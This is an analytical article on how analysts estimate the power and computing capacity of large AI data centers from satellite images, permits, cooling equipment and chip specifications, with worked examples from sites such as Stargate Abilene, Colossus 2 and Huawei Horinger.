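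Building permits often give completion dates, which can slip. A Texas filing gave December 2025 as the completion date for the data halls in Abilene's Building 2, and Epoch AI uses that date because it is consistent with the images. According to another filing, Building 4 would be finished by March 2026, but the building probably didn't start operating until late May.

A site can also have more equipment than its permits allow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had clearance for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

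### From fans to megawatts

Most of the estimate depends on the cooling units. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features visible in an image: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit occupies. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers each have their own version. Two formulas then give the site's power:

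IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The estimate includes a cooling overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity has to be larger than the IT power. Epoch AI uses default peak PUEs of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, but air cooling tends to need a higher ratio than evaporative cooling.

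Omaha is the published example. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI gives the model's output as 210.5 MW of cooling and compares it with the air permit, which states that the towers circulate up to 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, and one such ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

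144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit's total covers 14 towers, not seven. NDEE lists them in two buildings, with two fan cells per tower and 5,160 gallons a minute per cell, so the total is 28 × 5,160, or 144,480 gallons a minute. Seven towers account for half of that flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

Either the model's estimate for the building in the image is twice the correct value, or the 210.5 MW covers both buildings and the description of the image is wrong. The second is more likely, because Epoch AI currently estimates 79 MW of IT power per building. Cooling of 105 MW would be 1.33 times that, a plausible overhead, while 210.5 MW would be 2.7 times.

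Even 1.33 is rather high. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a building with 79 MW of IT power draws 95 MW in total, and it can't give off more heat than that. So either the towers have at least 10 MW of spare capacity or the peak PUE is higher than 1.2. Cleanview's figure for the first building is 87 MW, which suggests a lower ratio and therefore more spare cooling. Spare capacity is common because operators want to be able to take a tower out of service, and it is one reason the cooling overhead has to be estimated.

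### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

A forecaster with several independent sources doesn't have to rely on the cooling model alone. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. Taking the midpoint of the range instead would have given about 165 MW, or 12% more.

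The developer's own announcement shows why the sources disagreed. Crusoe (2025) gave 1.2 GW for all eight buildings, or 150 MW each, and "200+ megawatts" for the first two, or about 100 MW each, even though the buildings are nearly identical. The higher per-building figure fits facility power and the lower one fits IT power, but the announcement doesn't label either.

It also stated that each building could hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which allows a separate calculation. When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI uses this formula:

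IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Each of these GPUs is rated at about 1.2 kW, or about 1.84 kW with its share of the rest of the server. With a factor of 1.14 for networking and other IT equipment, 50,000 GPUs need about 105 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the building needs 147 MW, the same as the value chosen. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than counting fans but seldom has a chip count to start from.

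The power supply at Abilene would have been a poor guide to how much power the site needs. Permits for its gas turbines add up to 360 MW, according to Cleanview. That is more than the first two buildings need and about a third of what all eight need.

In September 2026 Oracle said that six buildings had 618 MW, or 103 MW of IT power each, the same as Crusoe's earlier figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a public log of changes to its estimates, had listed 843 MW for the finished campus, or about 105 MW per building. Epoch lowered this to 824 MW in October, a correction of 2%. The estimate was this close because the developer had disclosed so much, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the method is at sites whose developers disclose little.

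### How accurate the estimates are

Estimating cooling capacity from the fans is the uncertain step. The same chiller removes more or less heat depending on the water temperature, the weather and the fan speed, and an image doesn't show what values the designers assumed. Based on product specifications, Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what its model predicts.

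The errors it has found are smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's output was between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. It includes only two cases, and Omaha, the published one, has the discrepancy described above. Many of the reference values are themselves estimates. Epoch AI also tuned the model on the reference data after initially finding a larger maximum error, so the 77–118% range partly measures how well the model fits the sites it was tuned on. Errors at new sites will probably be larger. Epoch AI's broader estimate, that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, seems a better guide. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that implies an 80% chance that the true value is between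 about 360 and 700 MW.

Sites whose owners later disclose figures make a fairer test, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the best one so far. In the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025 and estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers in early September and also gives 200 MW. SpaceX later described the first cluster in its stock-market filing as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that to mean server power, which implies 239 MW of IT power.

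The chip count was right, and the power estimate from chillers was about 16% too low, unless the company added more chillers before the cluster started in October. The two teams' counts were almost the same, which suggests that most of the error comes from the conversion rather than the counting.

By June 2026 the filing implied 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, while the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. This is a weaker test because the filing described the last 400 MW of servers as a coming expansion, and Epoch AI concluded that the expansion was finished partly because the cooling equipment and turbines were in place.

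The method can expose a large exaggeration even with errors of 10–20%, or even a factor of 1.4. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that in January 2026 satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling capacity at Colossus 2, despite claims of 1 GW. Even if that estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4, the site had less than half of the claimed capacity.

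### Where the method fails

The largest known error came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI used its cooling-tower model to estimate the power of the first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. The analysts realized this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers.

From above, Fairwater's fans are easy to mistake for cooling-tower fans. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 of them, each twenty feet (about 6 meters) across, slightly larger than the ones in Omaha. A cooling tower removes a lot of heat by evaporating water, but Fairwater's water stays in a sealed loop and the fans only blow air past it, so each fan removes much less. At Omaha's rate of about 7.5 MW per fan, 172 fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, and somewhat more given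 their larger size, so wrongly treating them as cooling-tower fans should give an estimate near 1.5 GW.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the first result and roughly 2 MW per fan. Its listed evidence includes images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data, but not the cooling model. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, identifies the site from photographs as a 450 MW project that Microsoft had planned there. That is close to the new figure times 1.2, which is 443 MW.

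Epoch AI's cooling model leaves out Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. For now, estimates for these buildings have to come from permits, company statements or the generators, which are visible in rows at Amazon's site in Mississippi. Indoor chillers cause the same difficulty at other companies' sites.

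Generator capacity can also be a poor proxy for a site's power. Generators cover the whole load at Omaha, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that an AI developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, so it may not want to pay for enough diesel engines to run every chip through a power cut. In such cases, an analyst who equates a site's power with its generator capacity will get a figure that is much too low. Air permits are therefore safer as a check on other evidence than as the only source.

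A single image can also include equipment that the operator later stops using. In October 2025, Colossus 1 had both air-cooled chillers and large cooling towers. According to Epoch AI, the operator had disconnected or removed all the chillers by February 2026, and the towers did all the cooling. Adding up all the cooling equipment visible in October could have overstated the site's power. The current estimate is 340 MW of IT power, in line with the more than 300 MW that Anthropic rents there.

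Finally, even an accurate power estimate can lead to a wrong compute total, because an image doesn't show what a building is for. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it removed five data centers and a tent-like building from its entry for Meta's Prometheus site, after an industry expert familiar with the project explained that the tent wasn't for AI and that the 129,000 H100s assigned to the five data centers were elsewhere. The change lowered the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

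### How three trackers differ

Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and the Federation of American Scientists all use satellite images and permits, but they differ in how many sites they cover and how much of their work an outsider can check.

| | Main evidence | What it produces | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Images, permits, company statements, cooling and chip models | Power, compute and cost over time for the largest AI sites | Data, formulas, calculations and log of changes |
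| SemiAnalysis | Images read partly by software, permits, property records, power data | Capacity and forecasts for more than 5,000 sites | Occasional articles; the data is for paying clients |
| Federation of American Scientists | Images, compared with permits and announcements | A guide to reading images and two case studies | The whole study |

SemiAnalysis has the broadest evidence. It files freedom-of-information requests for power data, which can show how much a site draws, and uses computer vision to read images faster. It also compares the sites' total capacity with shipments of AI chips, so a large error in either should show up as a mismatch. But it delivers the results to clients in an Excel workbook, and the public can test them only when an article, such as the one on Colossus 2, gives the details of a site.

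Epoch AI covers far fewer sites but publishes nearly everything. Its *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) database is free to download and reuse with credit. The change log had more than 400 entries by early November 2026. A revision that month lowered the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 184 to 170 MW. Anyone who disagrees with a figure can look up the images and calculations behind it and redo the estimate, as the Omaha permit allows.

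The Federation of American Scientists' study gives more help with reading the images, but it has no power model of its own and refers readers to Epoch AI for the calculations. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, also worked on the annotated images in Epoch AI's database, so where the two sources agree about Colossus 1, they don't independently confirm each other.

The study includes one estimate that needs no cooling model. The local utility's map of Colossus 1 listed one planned substation at 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size, so the author inferred that it also had a capacity of 150 MW, and the utility's announcement confirmed this. But a substation's capacity is an upper limit on the power a site can draw through it, and sites often build substations well before they need them.

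Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from satellite images. The power estimates for Colossus 2 and Omaha are better than that argument would suggest, as long as the analyst identifies the cooling equipment correctly. The objection still holds for the type and number of chips, because images don't show the inside of the building. SemiAnalysis could estimate 110,000 GPUs from 200 MW at Colossus 2 only because it already knew which GPUs the company was installing.

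## Converting power into computing capacity

Satellite images and permits can show how much power a site has, but not which chips use it. If a forecaster knows the IT power and knows or guesses the type of chip, two formulas give the compute. Epoch AI uses them for most of the sites in its database:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

compute = chips × peak 8-bit performance per chip

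Chip power is the chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most it can draw continuously, which manufacturers usually publish. Server overhead accounts for the rest of the server, and IT overhead accounts for networking and other equipment. Epoch AI sets IT overhead to 1.14 for every type of chip. Dividing the compute by the IT power gives the compute per megawatt, which depends only on the chip and the two overheads.

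### An H100 and a GB200 rack

Nvidia gives the H100 a TDP of 700 W. Its DGX H100 server contains eight of them and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per GPU, so the server overhead is 1.82. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 1.45 kW of IT power per GPU. One megawatt of IT power therefore supports about 690 H100s, or 690 H100e, since an H100 is one H100e by definition.

The 10.2 kW figure is a maximum, and real installations may need a little less. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 139 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, or 1.39 kW per H100 and about 720 H100e per megawatt.

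Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Each GPU draws 1.2 kW, or 1.84 kW with its share of the rest of the server, so the rack's servers need about 132 kW. IT overhead brings the total to about 151 kW of IT power. Nvidia lists the rack's performance as 720×10^15 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the usable figure is half that, 360×10^15, which equals 182 H100e. Dividing 182 by 0.151 MW gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt.

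That is 1.7 times the figure for the H100s at Colossus 1. Most of the gain comes from the GPU, which performs about 1.5 times as many operations per joule. The rest comes from the server, whose overhead fell from about 1.74 to 1.53.

A forecaster who knows only facility power can first divide it by the peak PUE to get IT power. GB200 racks then provide about 1,010 H100e per megawatt of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, and about 860 at 1.4.

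Knowing what someone else's conversion includes is just as important. Ontiveros and colleagues inferred 110,000 GPUs from 200 MW at Colossus 2, or 1.82 kW per GPU. That figure covers the servers but not the network between them, so using it to convert IT power would overstate the number of chips by 15%.

Nvidia's product names cause a larger error. A "GB200" is strictly a board with two B200 GPUs, and an NVL72 rack has 36 such boards. But people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* counted the 400,000 GB200s planned for Stargate Abilene as boards and so arrived at 800,000 accelerators.

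The correct reading is 400,000 GPUs. At 2.09 kW each, they need 836 MW of IT power, or 1,170 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, which fits within the 1.2 GW planned for the whole site. 800,000 GPUs would need 1,670 MW for IT power alone.

### Compute per megawatt by chip

The same calculation works for other chips, but Google, Amazon and Huawei publish less about their servers. For their chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from Nvidia's GB200 rack. If Amazon's servers need more or less supporting equipment than Nvidia's, the estimates for Amazon's sites are off by the same proportion.

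| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 1.2 kW | 620 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 1.4 kW | 720 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.9 kW | 750 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 1.2 kW | 1,050 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2.5 | 2.1 kW | 1,210 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 1.6 kW | 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 8.8 | 3.7 kW | 2,400 |

The Ascend row uses the chip's 700 W TDP. The Amazon, Google and Rubin rows are worked backward from Epoch AI's estimates for sites that have, or probably will have, those chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 686,000 H100e on 910 MW for the first 16 buildings, which use Trainium2, and projects another 928,000 on 888 MW for 14 buildings with Trainium3. Introl's *AI Accelerators Beyond GPUs* gives the performance of one Trainium3 as 2.52×10^15 operations per second. The TPU row assumes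 that the newest building at Google's Omaha site has only v7 chips, each worth about 2.3 H100s according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

The Rubin row is the least certain. Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, due in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists its 8-bit performance as 17.5×10^15 operations per second. The power per chip is calculated from the 3.6 million H100e and 1,526 MW that Epoch AI expects across nine buildings at Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028, on the assumption that those buildings will run Rubin.

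Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. The claim probably describes speed on some particular task, because it can't refer to peak 8-bit operations. A Rubin chip performs 3.5 times as many of those as a Blackwell chip, so a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt would require it to draw a third less power, but Nvidia's chips have drawn more with each generation. The projection for Wisconsin implies a gain of about 2-fold, so multiplying Blackwell's 1,210 by 5.4 would give a result about 2.7 times as high.

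Over a longer period, the improvement in the chips alone has been fairly steady. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the 16-bit operations that each chip performs per joule at its rated power:

| Chip | Release year | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 0.42 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.41 |
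| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.25 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.08 |

From the V100 to the B200, efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or doubled about every three years. However, the B300 is slightly less efficient than the B200 by this measure. The table doesn't show the further gain of roughly a factor of two that developers got by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

### Guessing the chip from owner and date

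For most sites, outsiders don't know which chips are installed. Epoch AI infers them from who owns the chips and when the building opened. It estimates how many chips of each type the large companies bought in each quarter, and assumes that chips start running one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026 uses a mix of TPU v6e and v7, and that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

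The type of chip in a data center depends on who owns the chips, and the owner may be neither the landlord nor the user. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1. Google mostly deploys its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips, while Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI mainly use Nvidia chips.

This rule is becoming less reliable. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, plans to sell them to other companies, including Anthropic, so TPUs may soon run in buildings unconnected to Google. The date can also be misleading. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a v7, which suggests that the shipments already included a faster model.

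The method has less information to work with in China, because Epoch AI attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Using Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns to work out what xAI's data centers contain would be circular, because those figures come from Epoch AI's own study of the data centers.

The error from guessing the wrong chip varies a lot. With 500 MW of IT power, a site would have about 700,000 H100e if it ran TPU v7 chips, 605,000 with GB200 racks, 375,000 with Trainium2, 360,000 with H100s and 310,000 with Ascend 910Cs. Confusing a B200 with a B300 changes the estimate by about 5%, since the two have the same 8-bit peak and the B300 draws slightly more power. Confusing H100s with Trainium2 changes it by no more than that, even though the chips have little in common. But assuming GB200 racks everywhere would put New Carlisle at 1.25 million H100e, 53% above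 Epoch AI's estimate.

### Testing the proxy on real sites

Power is a good proxy for compute if sites with more power also have proportionally more compute. Epoch AI's estimates for eight sites, as they stood in early November 2026, are a rough test:

| Site | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW | Basis of the compute figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 789 | Power; owner's chip count as a check on part of it |
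| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,175 | Chip counts in a company filing |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,237 | Chips per building, from the developer |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,209 | Power; chip type disclosed |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 812 | Chip counts from Elon Musk |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 | Power; chip type inferred |
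| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 557 | Power; chip type inferred |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 | Power; chip type inferred |

New Carlisle was the largest site by power but only third by compute, because a Trainium2 delivers less compute per watt than a Blackwell GPU. Abilene had more compute with 213 MW less power. Google's newer chips can instead place a site higher by compute than by power. Epoch AI ranked Google's northern site in Pryor, Oklahoma, fifth in the world by compute, with 637,000 H100e, but it wasn't among the top five by power. The fifth-largest site by power had 473 MW, so the Pryor site must have had less than that, and therefore more than 1,340 H100e per megawatt.

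Still, the ratios differ by at most a factor of 2.6, while the sites' power differs by a factor of 6. Power is therefore a reasonable way to distinguish large sites from small ones, but not to rank sites of similar size that use different chips.

For five of the eight sites in the table, Epoch AI calculated compute from power using the formula above, so those rows show what the formula implies for different chips but aren't evidence that it is correct. For example, Fairwater Atlanta's 1,209 H100e per megawatt is the formula's result for a GB200 rack, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site has exactly the same ratio.

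The real tests are the sites where chip counts come from someone else, and there the formula does well:

- At Colossus 2, SpaceX's filing lists about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs in three batches, with about 830 MW of server power, or 1.89 kW per GPU. The formula assumes 1.84 kW, so it would have overstated the compute by 3%.
- At Abilene, Epoch AI turns the developer's 50,000 GPUs per building into 127,000 H100e, the compute of 700 full racks. Applying the formula to the building's 103 MW gives 2% less.
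- At New Carlisle, the head of Amazon's cloud business stated in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running. Amazon rates a Trainium2 at 1.3×10^15 operations per second, so Epoch AI's 300,000 H100e for the seven buildings open at the time is about 457,000 chips, or 9% fewer.

These tests cover only sites where the chip type was known, and two of the three involve the same generation of Nvidia GPUs. They support the overheads in the formula but not guesses about which chips a site uses.

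Even a disclosed count can be uncertain. SpaceX's filing lists the last batch at Colossus 2 as "at least" 220,000 GPUs, and Cleanview estimates that the site has roughly 550,000 GPUs in total, 25% more than the filing's sum. In late November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, adding 363,000 H100e for 300 MW, or 1,210 per megawatt. Epoch AI probably calculated the added capacity from power, so the site is no longer a fully independent test of the formula.

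### Drift at a single site

Compute per megawatt also changes at the same address. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Google's Omaha site has 79 MW of IT power, but the chips get better from one building to the next:

| Building | Start of operation | Compute added | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 H100e | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 H100e | 1,410 |
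| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 H100e | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 H100e | 5,080 |

The site's power is set to rise by two thirds between late 2026 and mid-2028, from 237 to 395 MW, while its compute rises 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. Applying today's average of 840 H100e per megawatt to the finished site would give 332,000 H100e, just over a third of the projected figure.

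The projection is doubtful because it depends on the performance of chips that Google hasn't deployed yet. Building 5 would have more than twice the compute per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Microsoft's new Wisconsin buildings, which should open two months earlier. Google's chips may be that much better at 8-bit arithmetic in 2028, but such a large gap between two of the best-funded buyers is a reason for caution. The figures for the first three buildings are more reliable, and compute per megawatt nearly tripled across them in a little over two years.

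Owners can also replace the chips in an old building. If Google refitted Building 1 with the type of chips used in Building 3, the site would gain about 71,000 H100e with no added power capacity, and the change might not be visible from above.

Older chips lower the average compute per watt at any site that has been growing for a while. At Colossus 1, 200,000 H100-generation GPUs use 278 MW, and 30,000 newer ones use 62 MW. The newer GPUs are 13% of the chips but provide 27% of the compute. A site's conversion factor should therefore be an average over its buildings or batches of chips, weighted by their power, rather than the factor for its owner's newest chip.

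### Halls that aren't full

The formula assumes that chips use all of the IT power, but they don't always. The best-documented exception is Huawei's site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, which had the lowest compute per megawatt in the table above.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists three buildings at the Horinger site as operational, with 170 MW of IT power. A fourth should follow in late December 2026. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a summary of Epoch AI's study, the three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI inferred the chip counts from Huawei's sales. It compared its power estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

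At 620 H100e per megawatt, 170 MW of Ascend 910Cs would provide about 105,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger is 81,000 because it also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use. The estimate is low because the 910C has about half the compute per megawatt of a GB200 rack and about a quarter of the racks are probably empty.

The reported 76% rate is for the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the site, not for Huawei's buildings specifically. If Huawei fills its racks better than its neighbors, the site could have up to a third more compute. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly run for ByteDance, that has 557 H100e per megawatt, 17% more than Horinger. Both campuses use the same chip, so the chip can't explain the difference.

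When a data hall in the United States is only partly filled, the reason is usually that its chips are still being installed. Epoch AI allows about three months for Oracle to install 50,000 GPUs in Abilene's first building. Colossus 1 had 25,000 H100s running in August 2024 and 100,000 three weeks later. Counting a building's full compute from the day it opens therefore dates that compute weeks or months too early.

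Installed chips can also lack the cooling or power they need to run. In the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 MW and from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e while SpaceXAI was replacing the site's chillers with cooling towers. The GPUs presumably stayed in their racks during the work, and Epoch AI restored both figures in November.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

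The conversions so far have expressed capacity in H100e, which counts only peak operations, so two sites with the same H100e can differ a good deal in what they can do. Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses it, but warns that memory and software are critical to a chip's performance.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is the most important omission for running models. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters and the chip reads 4 terabytes per second, it can read them all at most 40 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users at once lets them share each pass, but the limit on passes per second remains.

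Chips with the same H100e rating can differ greatly in speed. Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 both perform 1×10^15 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.5 H100e. But the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory and the 950DT reads 4, so the 950DT can be up to 2.5 times as fast at generating text. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the PR for processing prompts, which needs more arithmetic and less reading from memory than generating text does.

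In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative to H100e, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Using H100e to estimate how many copies of a model could run would therefore have understated that year's growth by almost half.

The connections between chips matter because large models don't fit on a single chip. An Ascend 910C has about a third of a Blackwell GPU's performance, but Huawei links 384 of them into one system, the CloudMatrix 384. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts this system at 300×10^15 16-bit operations per second, almost double the figure for a GB200 NVL72 rack, and at 2.1 times the rack's memory bandwidth. But at the figures used above, the 384 chips need about 470 kW of IT power, three times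 as much as the rack. Horinger therefore trails American sites by less in the size of job it can handle than in compute per megawatt.

The number format also complicates the conversion, because an H100e counts 8-bit operations on either integers or floating-point numbers, and training generally needs floating-point numbers. The 910C's 8-bit rating appears to be for integers, while its published floating-point rate is 752×10^12 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The newer Ascend 950 handles 8-bit floating-point numbers at twice its 16-bit rate, according to *Ascend 910*, a technical reference page on Huawei's chips.

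This produces an odd result at Horinger, where Epoch AI projects that a building with room for 100,000 Ascend 950DT chips will open in 2028 and add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW. That is about 270 H100e per megawatt, far below the 480 in the existing buildings, which use older chips. The 950DT counts as only 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. But it may be faster for training in 8-bit floating point, because the 910C would have to run the same job with 16-bit numbers, at 752×10^12 operations per second compared with the 950DT's 1,000×10^12.

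With 4-bit numbers, which are becoming common for running models, the order of the chips changes again. Tom's Hardware lists two Ascend chips planned for 2027, the 960DT and 960PR, with the same 8-bit performance as Nvidia's H200 from 2023, about 2×10^15. With 4-bit numbers the 960DT reaches 4×10^15 and the 960PR reaches 8×10^15, while the table has no 4-bit figure for the H200 at all. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, is 28% slower than Nvidia's B300 in 8-bit arithmetic and about equal in 4-bit. (Some of the 8-bit figures in that table include sparsity and others don't, so the B300's 10×10^15 has to be halved before any comparison.)

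How much of its peak performance a chip reaches depends on software. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70–75% of their peak when multiplying large matrices. For the 910C, they use a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the chip has about 60% of an H100's performance. They take this to mean 60% of the H100's peak, which is about 80% of the 910C's own peak. If DeepSeek instead compared the 910C with the speed an H100 actually reaches, the 910C reaches only about 58% of its peak, and its real value would be nearer 0.6 H100e than 0.76. These are tests of single chips. A whole training run reaches a lower share of peak, which is better considered together with how much of a site is available for training.

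### When a power figure is accurate enough

The error added by the conversion depends mostly on whether the chip type is known. If it is, the conversion adds an error of perhaps 10% to an IT power estimate that may be off by a factor of 1.4. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.42, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the power estimate. If the chip could equally well be one with 1.6 times the compute per megawatt, the combined factor rises to about 1.8.

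That is enough for some questions, such as whether a site with 500 MW of IT power could train a model with 10^27 operations in 90 days. At 40% of peak, GB200 racks would perform 3.7×10^27 operations in that time, and H100s 2.2×10^27. Even if the site had H100s and the power estimate was too high by a factor of 1.4, it could still train the model. A site full of Ascend 910Cs would be borderline, because they would have to train with 16-bit numbers and would perform just under 10^27 operations.

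Power is also enough to compare the compute of sites that use the same generation of chips. Microsoft runs Blackwell GPUs at both Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin, so Atlanta, which has 72% more IT power, very probably has about 72% more compute.

Power capacity alone isn't enough to rank New Carlisle against Colossus 2, or to compare a site in 2024 with one in 2028. Comparisons between countries are the most prone to error because their chips differ systematically. Horinger has 18% of the IT power that Colossus 2 had in early November 2026, but according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* it has only 7% of the compute. Someone comparing China with the United States in megawatts would credit a site like Horinger with about two and a half times the computing capacity it has.

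## Using floor space and land area as a measure

Some announcements give only a data center's floor area or land area. A forecaster then has to estimate the IT power before converting it into compute. This extra step can add a large error, because two buildings of the same size can differ in power by more than a factor of four.

### Why the industry stopped counting square feet

Floor area was once the easiest figure to get. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that its author ranked the world's largest data centers by square feet in 2010 because that was the best metric available. The largest was 350 East Cermak in Chicago, a 1.1-million-square-foot building where telecom networks connect. The same author's 2015 update still relied mostly on floor area and building counts. Power was becoming the key metric by then, but few operators disclosed it.

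Data-center landlords already measured their business in power. DuPont Fabros Technology, which leased large computer rooms to technology companies, explained in its *Form 10-K* for 2013 that its rents depended mainly on the power it made available, not the space, because customers judged a data center mainly by its critical load (another name for IT power). In 2018 its founder, Hossein Fateh, described the growth of the business purely in megawatts. He said that the largest deal of 2001 was 3.5 MW, that the same customer leased 35 MW in 2016, and that he expected deals of 350 MW from 2022.

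Floor area works as a measure of computing only while racks draw similar amounts of power, and they no longer do.

### Rack density

Rack density is the power, in kilowatts, that one rack of equipment draws at full load. ACC7, a building that DuPont Fabros opened in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2014 and leased to companies such as Facebook, is an example from before the AI boom. According to Data Center Knowledge, a trade news site, each of its 28 computer rooms had 1.486 MW of critical load and space for about 378 racks, or about 4 kW per rack. Each room could support up to 2.1 MW, or 5.6 kW per rack.

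| Period | Kind of rack | Power per rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Cabinets at ACC7 | 4–6 kW |
| 2023–2024 | Racks of H100-generation GPUs | about 40 kW |
| 2025 | Typical rack in a data center without AI | about 10 kW |
| 2025 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 130–140 kW |
| 2025 | Custom racks in the largest US government supercomputers | up to 400 kW |

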